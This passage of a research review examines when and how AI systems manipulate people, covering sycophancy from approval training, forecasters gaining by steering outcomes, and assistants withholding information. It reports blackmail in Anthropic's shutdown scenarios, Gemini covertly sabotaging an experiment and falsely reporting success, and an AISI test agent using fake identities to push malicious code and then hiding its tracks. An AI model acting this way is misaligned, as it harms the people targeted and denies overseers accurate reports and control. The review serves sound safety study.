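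Evidence from Anthropic's Claude suggests that the problem with ratings is general. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or values, or making personal decisions for them. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-up than average. A company training on those ratings would have been rewarding conversations that may have left users worse off. This doesn't mean that Claude was manipulating people, since many of them had asked it to tell them what to do.

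People may also come to rely more on systems that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more.

### When the goal changes with the person

A user who believes a false booking confirmation will be furious at the airport. A system can also influence people by changing what they want, which leaves them sincerely content.

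*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies systems that aim to satisfy preferences they can also change. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first one it shows him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gains the system 100 points. A system that scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time therefore breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third. Bob would originally have wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to like them, but after his preferences change he would want it always to show them.

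The system gains from this even if nothing in the wider world depends on Bob's decisions, because Bob judges its work and it can replace him with a more generous judge. The narrow reading therefore fails here too, and in a way that is harder to detect, since asking Bob whether he is happy will not reveal that anything went wrong.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences, the system can change the first to the second with a known action, and the change is permanent. If the system's long-run average reward per step would be higher after the change than the best it could get without it, then changing the person is optimal whenever the system plans far enough ahead. This is because the system gives up a limited amount of reward to change someone, but keeps gaining extra reward afterwards. If it gives up 300 points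 to change somebody's tastes and then gets an extra 2 points a day, it recovers the loss after 150 days.

Short-sighted systems aren't necessarily safe, because some kinds of influence benefit a system only in the short run. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

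Fixing the goal at what the person originally wanted isn't enough either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, and would have to change his preferences to do it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Every one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing.

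### Predictions that change what they predict

An AI forecaster may have an incentive to influence what people decide, even though its task is only to predict what will happen. People act on forecasts, and some events are easier to forecast than others, so a forecaster could become more accurate by issuing forecasts that lead people to make the easier events happen.

Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If it announces 50%, some depositors withdraw their money and the bank does have a 50% chance of failing. If it announces 95%, nearly everyone withdraws and the chance becomes 95%. Either forecast would be accurate. The system's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. With the 50% forecast, its expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. With the 95% forecast, it is 0.95 × ln 0.95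 + 0.05 × ln 0.05, or about −0.20, so the system does better by starting a bank run.

Under this kind of score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes, provided the forecast can't affect the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains why this fails when the forecast has consequences. The score is higher on average when the result is more certain, so the forecaster gains by making it more certain.

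Sometimes the forecaster has to lie to do so. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker asks for a forecast of two options and picks the one that looks better. Suppose the delivery company wants its depot to open on time, and is choosing between a northern site with a 50% chance and a southern site with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the company builds in the north and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it instead gives the northern site a 20% chance and reports the southern figure honestly, the company builds in the south and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the company doesn't build in the north.

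The harm could be much worse than a late depot. In another of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any prediction above 70% would be badly wrong, because the patient would then get the extra care. The most accurate prediction available is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care, so the patient would probably die.

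A forecaster trained only on historical data has had no chance to learn this, because its predictions could not change the past. Hudson lists ways the behaviour could still arise. A system might compare possible forecasts by the score each would get. It might carry a strategy over from historical data to situations where its forecasts affect outcomes. Or competition might favour forecasters whose predictions came true, whatever the reason.

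Forecasting is a weaker objection to the claim than approval training. The bank fails because of what depositors decide, and the depot goes south because of what the company decides, so forecasting is consistent with both readings of the claim. But it refutes the assumption that a system has no reason to influence a decision if it has no preference about the result. The forecaster would do just as well if the bank were certain to survive. And if automated traders caused the run, the forecaster could benefit from the effect of its own prediction without manipulating anyone.

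### Assistants that want what the person wants

All the systems so far have had goals that could conflict with the person's. But even a system with exactly the same goal as its user doesn't always tell her everything.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this using games in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal. Only the person knows exactly what the goal is, and neither can see everything that is going on. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it chooses an action that gives her less information than another available action with otherwise the same effects.

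Often the assistant does best by being open. Suppose it tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. If she can't tell whether it worked, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on the log so she can see any errors, she runs the experiment only when it will work, which gives them both 0.5 on average. The assistant reveals its own failures because its score depends on whether the work gets done. The approval-trained chatbot hid its failures because its score depended on the user's opinion of the booking.

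But when the assistant knows something that she does not, it can do best by hiding true information from her. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If five are available and two work, a random choice succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant leaves the other three off the list, she succeeds every time.

That incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell her what it knows without giving anything up. Emmons and colleagues prove that in either case there is always a best strategy that hides nothing. They also prove, more generally, that there is always a best strategy that hides nothing once we count what she can infer from the assistant's policy. For example, if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the short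 list than she would have from the full one. As with the prosecutor's investigation, the case for calling the removal manipulation is much stronger if she doesn't know the policy.

The assistant has a different incentive when it wants to learn what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two nearly identical computers, and the assistant will later have to make many choices for her between two very different kinds. It could disguise one of the computers as the other kind, watch which she picks, and use what it learns to make the later choices. This is much closer to manipulation, because it gives her a false belief about her options. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she likes and the assistant can tell her what it knows.

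The last incentive comes from human error, and better communication doesn't remove it. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one of which is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. An assistant can give her a long manual, from which she would learn which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she would learn only which is better. With the summary, she would expect an average advantage of 4. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 points on average. With the manual, she almost never makes a mistake when the difference is 7, but she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when it is 1. Her average is then 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

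This last result depends on a particular model of error, which the researchers did not test on people. They also point out that the theorem about communication has a practical weakness, because explaining things takes time and people may not understand the explanation. An assistant with a loyal goal could therefore still have some reason to hide things from a busy user.

Most of these cases fit the claim on either reading, because the assistant hides information to improve a decision the user is about to make. They show that manipulation doesn't require a conflict of interest. In the disguised computer case, though, the assistant wants the user's choice mainly as evidence of her tastes, and would want it even if the choice itself made no difference. An AI can therefore have reason to mislead people to learn what they know, as well as to influence what they decide.

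People can also matter to an AI system because other systems are learning from them. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people, each with an AI system that makes vaccines for them, who disagree about how much of each type to make. The systems do all the manufacturing, but each has to learn what its own user wants, so one can gain by interfering with the other's user to change what the other system learns. In Ward's example, it poisons her so that she gives no feedback. It could instead manipulate her by misleading her about the vaccines.

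Ward argues that a system will choose to manipulate someone if doing so is worth more to it than observing what they would have done otherwise. A system that thinks people's values are similar can learn about its own user by watching another person, which gives it a reason not to manipulate that person. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this protection is temporary, because once the system has learned all it can from the other person, it loses nothing by manipulating them.

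### Manipulation by habit

Some manipulation gains the system nothing. Training tends to reward a behaviour in particular situations, but models often extend it to others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one version of a setting consistently spread to other versions, and often to quite different settings. Meta's chatbot, after learning that users send hearts in response to goodbyes, repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish and presumably would not send one.

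A likely explanation is that training removes a behaviour where it lowers the reward and leaves it alone where it has no effect on reward. In the therapy experiment, the model lost points when it encouraged the wrong user to gamble, so it learned to be selective. If no users had objected, it would have had no incentive to distinguish between them.

Much of the flattery in current models may also be a habit copied from example answers, before any training on human ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce the answers that raters preferred. After the imitation stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after learning from preferences. Learning from preferences raised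 the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four, and lowered it in some of the others.

This is a serious problem for the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from approval training, but less so for the claim that approval training can cause manipulation. The models in the study learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI and Williams and colleagues rewarded models based on how users reacted to the models' own replies. The example answers may also have passed on habits from earlier approval training, since developers, including OpenAI, often take such answers from existing models. Still, Yang and colleagues show that sycophancy in a model is weak evidence that ratings caused it.

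After release, everything an approval-trained model does is in one sense habit, because a thumbs-up changes nothing inside the model unless the company continues to train it. The model may still have learned to pursue approval, or it may only have learned to write flattering things. One test, as with Maria's assistant, is whether it stops flattering users when it has nothing to gain. When Williams and colleagues had their model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user and seldom showed an openly harmful motive. That looks more like a learned way of writing than a pursuit of approval, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers.

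Both readings of the claim are about when manipulation benefits a system, so both are compatible with a system manipulating people out of habit. Neither reading, then, guarantees that a system with nothing to gain won't manipulate people.

The most defensible version of the claim is that an AI system gains from manipulating people only if what they decide, believe, feel, want or reveal affects how well it achieves its goal, directly or through another system. Manipulation must also serve that goal better than the alternatives. The narrower version, which considers only people's decisions, is right about one important kind of system. Such a system has a fixed goal in the outside world, its success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it needs nothing from people except their decisions.

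## Do present AI systems manipulate people when a human decision stands in their way?

Present AI systems sometimes deceive or pressure people whose decisions stand in their way, even when nobody has told them to. It is much less clear how often this happens outside tests, or whether the systems do it because it helps them achieve their goals.

If a system is calculating, it should manipulate less when one of the conditions that applied to the planning officer fails. If it is playing a role, it should also respond to things that don't affect its incentives, such as its name or how much the situation resembles a thriller. If it is following a habit learned in training, it should continue even when manipulation is no longer useful. The most informative evidence therefore comes from changing one of these factors and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

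### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known tests are Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025. The researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. In the blackmail version, the model learned that the company planned to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. It could then threaten to tell his wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic found misaligned behaviour across 16 models from several developers, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025).

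The blackmail experiments are relevant because they test whether a model will target a person whose decision blocks it, although blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes two triggers for blackmail, the prospect of the model being replaced and a conflict between its goal and the company's. Either would give a model that pursues its goal a reason to change the executive's mind.

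The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. A secret affair, a looming shutdown and an AI that can read everyone's email make a familiar plot, and the model may simply have been continuing the story.

Anthropic's researchers now largely agree. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when Claude faced a situation outside that training, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

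Their best evidence is that, in a related scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude, even though the name didn't affect what the model stood to gain. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

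Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included the reasons for it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail and two other scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on chats in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best of these examples, with about 1/28 as much text.

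All this makes role-play a good explanation of much of the blackmail, but it doesn't rule out calculation, because a model playing a scheming AI still has to work out whom to threaten and with what. The blackmail also harms the executive whether or not the model is playing a role. A successful remedy doesn't prove what the cause was, so Anthropic went further than its experiments allow when it blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", as quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

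### Newer models and newer tests

According to heise, Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models also behaved well in a replication with 48 runs of the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios. Every model clearly refused to carry out the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit but were heading towards a refusal.

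These scores are less reassuring than they look, because the scenarios have been public since 2025 and newer models may have learned about them. Developers can also train models on very similar scenarios. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

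In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment at a fictional AI project, and the project lead overrules it and restricts where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. In the clearest case, it reasoned that the team would probably just restart the experiment if it was cancelled openly, so it made the experiment do nothing, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

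Gemini could interfere without Maya's agreement, but she could undo the interference. Her false belief made her less likely to do so, which makes this a better example of instrumental deception than the blackmail.

Most models faced with the same obstacle did not hide what they did. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models tested on this scenario never did so in 200 runs. Many overrode Maya openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time.

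Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates, because they were searching for failures and tailored the scenario to some models more than others. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It was only slightly more likely to interfere covertly in those runs, but so few runs are weak evidence either way.

### Pressure on software maintainers

Two incidents outside simulations involved maintainers of open-source software, who decide whether to accept code that strangers send them. An agent trying to get its code accepted needs their approval.

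Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent whose code was rejected by a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library. The agent published a personal attack on him to force him to reverse his decision. Both the pressure and the decision were real, but a single case can't show whether the agent had worked out that the attack might succeed or was imitating the way aggrieved people behave online.

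The July 2026 incident in AISI's own testing is documented in much more detail. AISI was testing whether seven models could break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also messaged other people to try to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

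Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete the challenge. There is no good honest argument for approving malicious code, so once the agent had chosen to seek that approval, it had few options besides deception and pressure.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agents from succeeding. AISI noticed the incident through unusual data transfers and stopped the tests within about an hour. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

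For this test, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, and it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. These conditions probably made the behaviour more likely, but they don't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent acted this way when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

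AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Most of the 19 separate actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The incident therefore shows that a model can do this unprompted, but it is weak evidence of how often one would. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

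### Why Mythos 5 did it

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, it may not have intended to manipulate anyone real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. They restarted the task just before the agent submitted the malicious code, using a summary of its work so far and a simulated internet. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not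 to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments to claim that the maintainer was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting this conclusion. One was based on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Another was that a responsible test would never involve attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer must be fictional.

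Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues call this behaviour motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported them, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check. They also report that Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5.

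This behavior is hard to explain as competent calculation. A stranger's software project would probably not have given the agent a way into AISI's simulated network. Each sign that the maintainer was an outsider therefore gave an agent that cared only about the challenge a reason to stop, because deceiving him would not help. A causal influence diagram would probably show no path from his decision to the agent's goal, but Mythos 5 acted as if there were one.

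Other results look more like calculation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the others in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the reasons in its written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The reasons were also mainly practical for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model deterred only by obstacles may attack more often as it gets better at overcoming them.

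Those percentages measure attacks in which manipulating a person was only one possible step. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a simulated human reviewer in 6%. The rates also come from cyber challenges, where a model might reasonably expect some targets to be part of the exercise.

Anthropic's later models attempted delivery much less often, with Mythos 5.1 doing so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

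GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought no real person was involved.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the restarted task often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior was smaller, and for three of them slight or absent, when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

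### Changing what manipulation is worth

The clearest way to test whether a model's manipulation is calculated is to change its incentives while keeping the situation the same. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) did this with six models in 13,590 scenarios in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They varied what the model stood to gain or lose, whether its instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, and how much manipulation would help it succeed.

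None of the targets were people. There were six environments:

- **Bargaining:** the model split a resource with a copy of itself.
- **Debate:** it argued for a false claim in front of a jury of other models.
- **Village:** it shared a common fund with five other models.
- **Sales:** it answered questions from a scripted buyer.
- **Committee:** it had a private tie to one of the candidates that it and four other models were assessing.
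- **Inbox:** it sorted emails for a fictional product manager.

The bargaining results are the best evidence that models calculate whether lying will benefit them. Two models each state how much they value the resource, then divide 100 tokens in proportion to their statements. If the true values are 20 and 80 and both models are honest, the first gets 20 tokens. If it claims 80 instead, it gets 50. Zaman and colleagues subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstatements. At 250, lying could never leave a model better off, and the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying.

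The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed, so its low rate of lying doesn't show that it weighed the penalty. Overall, it lied about as rarely as Claude Opus 4.7. Models with similar overall rates of lying can thus respond quite differently when the incentive to lie grows.

Incentives had more effect when they changed how the models could win or lose than when they only emphasised an objective the models already had. On the study's standardised scale, their average effect was 0.250 in bargaining and 0.181 in the committee, where they changed how the models could win or lose. It was between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four environments, where they only added emphasis. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt does nothing unless it changes the reward structure.

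That conclusion is too strong. The inbox effect averaged 0.079, but it was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4, while the other four models hardly responded. The bargaining penalty was also only a rule of the game. The researchers did not train any of the models on the resulting scores, whereas approval training changes the model itself. It would be safer to say that most of these models responded to a rule that penalized lying, and that some also responded to being told what counted as good performance.

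In the sales environment, whether the seller needed to manipulate the buyer affected the models' behavior more than the stated reward did. A seller with a good product can answer the buyer's questions truthfully and still make the sale, but telling the truth about a defective product would lose it. The models gave more false or misleading answers about worse products, though GPT-5.5's answers hardly changed with product quality. The overall pattern fits the idea that the incentive to manipulate grows as the honest reasons to buy get weaker, but a careless seller also has more to get wrong when the product is defective.

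Some of the other measures have little to do with manipulation. The village score is the share of its tokens that a model keeps, which is selfish but need not mislead anyone. The committee score is how much a model inflates its private ratings of its favourite before the discussion begins. This shows that incentives can bias a model's ratings, but not that they make it manipulate the other members.

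Permission to manipulate made a large difference in the inbox environment. The agent received a hidden instruction saying that emails on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. When the prompt explicitly allowed manipulation, four models withheld these emails from the user more often than other emails, by 25 to 72 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not. Permission didn't change the task or the stated incentive, so the increase in withholding looks more like compliance with the prompt than a calculation about how to improve performance.

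Zaman and colleagues also found no general tendency to manipulate across environments. The models' rankings in the first five environments had an average pairwise correlation of 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are too few to estimate each correlation precisely, but a low score in one environment is poor evidence of a low score in another.

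### Calculation, role-play and habit

The evidence that models can calculate whether deception will benefit them is stronger than the evidence that such calculation explains their worst behaviour. Most models in the bargaining game lied less when lying no longer helped them, but overstating one's position is normal in a negotiation, and each model was negotiating with a copy of itself. The behaviour in the blackmail research was much more serious, and changing the AI's character had a large effect on it even though the AI's incentives stayed the same.

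Mythos 5 fits neither explanation neatly. Its target was a real person, and no ready-made plot about an affair or a shutdown suggested what it should do. It planned its deception in detail and covered its tracks when challenged, which takes calculation. But it also persisted when the evidence suggested that the maintainer's approval was useless, which looks more like a habit of pressing on with a task. Training could produce both the calculation and the habit if it rewards finishing difficult tasks and gives a model little practice in abandoning a bad approach.

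A bad action can also have an innocent explanation that emerges only when someone investigates. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 found planted search results that defamed Anthropic, then fabricated results of its own. The model had interpreted the planted text as an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore, but it looked as if it was protecting its developer.

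The cause of the behavior makes little difference to the person targeted at the time, but it matters more for predicting what a model will do. If Mythos 5 had been calculating carefully, showing it that the maintainer had nothing to do with the challenge should have been enough to protect him, but it wasn't enough in AISI's simulations.

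## How well can AI systems change what people decide?

The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted in July 2026 refused its code, so his case shows only that a model may try to influence someone. Experiments are better evidence of whether it can succeed. In short text conversations, AI systems now change strangers' opinions more than expert human persuaders do, and they can get people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. There is much less evidence about choices that matter a great deal to the person making them.

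### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

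Relative to that baseline, the AI systems moved opinions about 13 points towards the position they were arguing for. They included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers had told them to rely on information. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
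| 87 selected online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected workers were the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

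The coaching lasted another eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

### More facts, true or false

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

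Slowing the AI systems changed several things at once, so this test alone can't show that the number of claims made the difference, but other results suggest that it did. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups of human and AI persuaders. Participants who talked to a slower AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

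Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, so giving people many factual claims was not necessarily rational persuasion. Participants were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but the data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion if the claims are true. The third is closer to manipulation, because a long list of poor arguments would work too.

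Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in a larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the prompt by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

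As Simon points out, tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and demographics had little effect in that project. This is some evidence against the popular idea that an AI can find everyone's weak spot. But Maria's budgeting assistant knew that debt frightens her, which is very different from knowing someone's age and politics.

A model that gets facts wrong while arguing may be producing whatever supports its case rather than lying. On Michael Klenk's account, that indifference to whether its reasons are real is enough to make the influence manipulative. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a system with a weak case also has little incentive to avoid inventing a stronger one, at least until somebody checks.

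### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion helps an AI system only if it leads to something the system's goal depends on, which is often an action. AISI researchers worked on all of these persuasion experiments. The institute has spent two years studying what AI can get people to believe and do, in dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used conversations with AI to try to get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The two experiments had 14,779 participants, and the conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the share rose from about 21% to about 40% after a conversation of roughly ten minutes.

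The petition research found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. It also found that conversations packed with information, which are good at changing opinions, are less good at getting people to take political action. A 13-point shift in someone's opinion of a policy is therefore weak evidence of how much more likely they are to act on it.

For this reason, the fourth experiment in the contest with human experts measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve. The canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person compared with a chat about something else, and Claude raised an extra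 21.3p. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

Linch thinks the researchers overstate this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donations. This is a fair objection to any claim about large gifts, but the experiment is still better evidence about decisions than an opinion scale, because participants gave up money they could have kept.

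Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1 and the chance to donate it, and neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

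If persuasion fades, that matters a great deal to a political campaign that talks to voters months before an election. It matters much less to the delivery company's agent, because the planning officer only has to stay convinced until she signs. If she changes her mind later, the approval may still stand.

### Advisers with hidden aims

The contests with human experts measured persuasion of any kind, so they can't show how much manipulation contributed. Two other projects studied AI systems with hidden aims.

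Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. After at least five exchanges, participants stated their final view and could act on it by making a commitment in principle and by committing money. The comparison group read information cards instead. The cards were also slanted, so the comparison measures what a conversation with a model adds to the effect of one-sided information.

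Gemini changed both beliefs and behaviour. Its manipulation differed between the three topics, and the results differed between participants in the UK, the US and India. A test on British voters may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model could influence an Indian patient. Developers also can't estimate the danger just by counting manipulative techniques, because using them more often didn't reliably make the model more successful.

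In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, many participants found advisers with hidden aims helpful. Each scenario had one good option and three worse ones. In the financial scenarios, the worse options included products that did not exist or were more than the buyer needed. In the emotional scenarios, they included blaming oneself or avoiding the problem.

Participants with a manipulative adviser switched to a worse financial option in about 60% of cases, compared with 28% or 36% for those with a neutral adviser (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with a manipulative adviser and 13% with a neutral one. In the financial scenarios, about 5% of participants switched to the best option after manipulative advice, compared with 32% after neutral advice.

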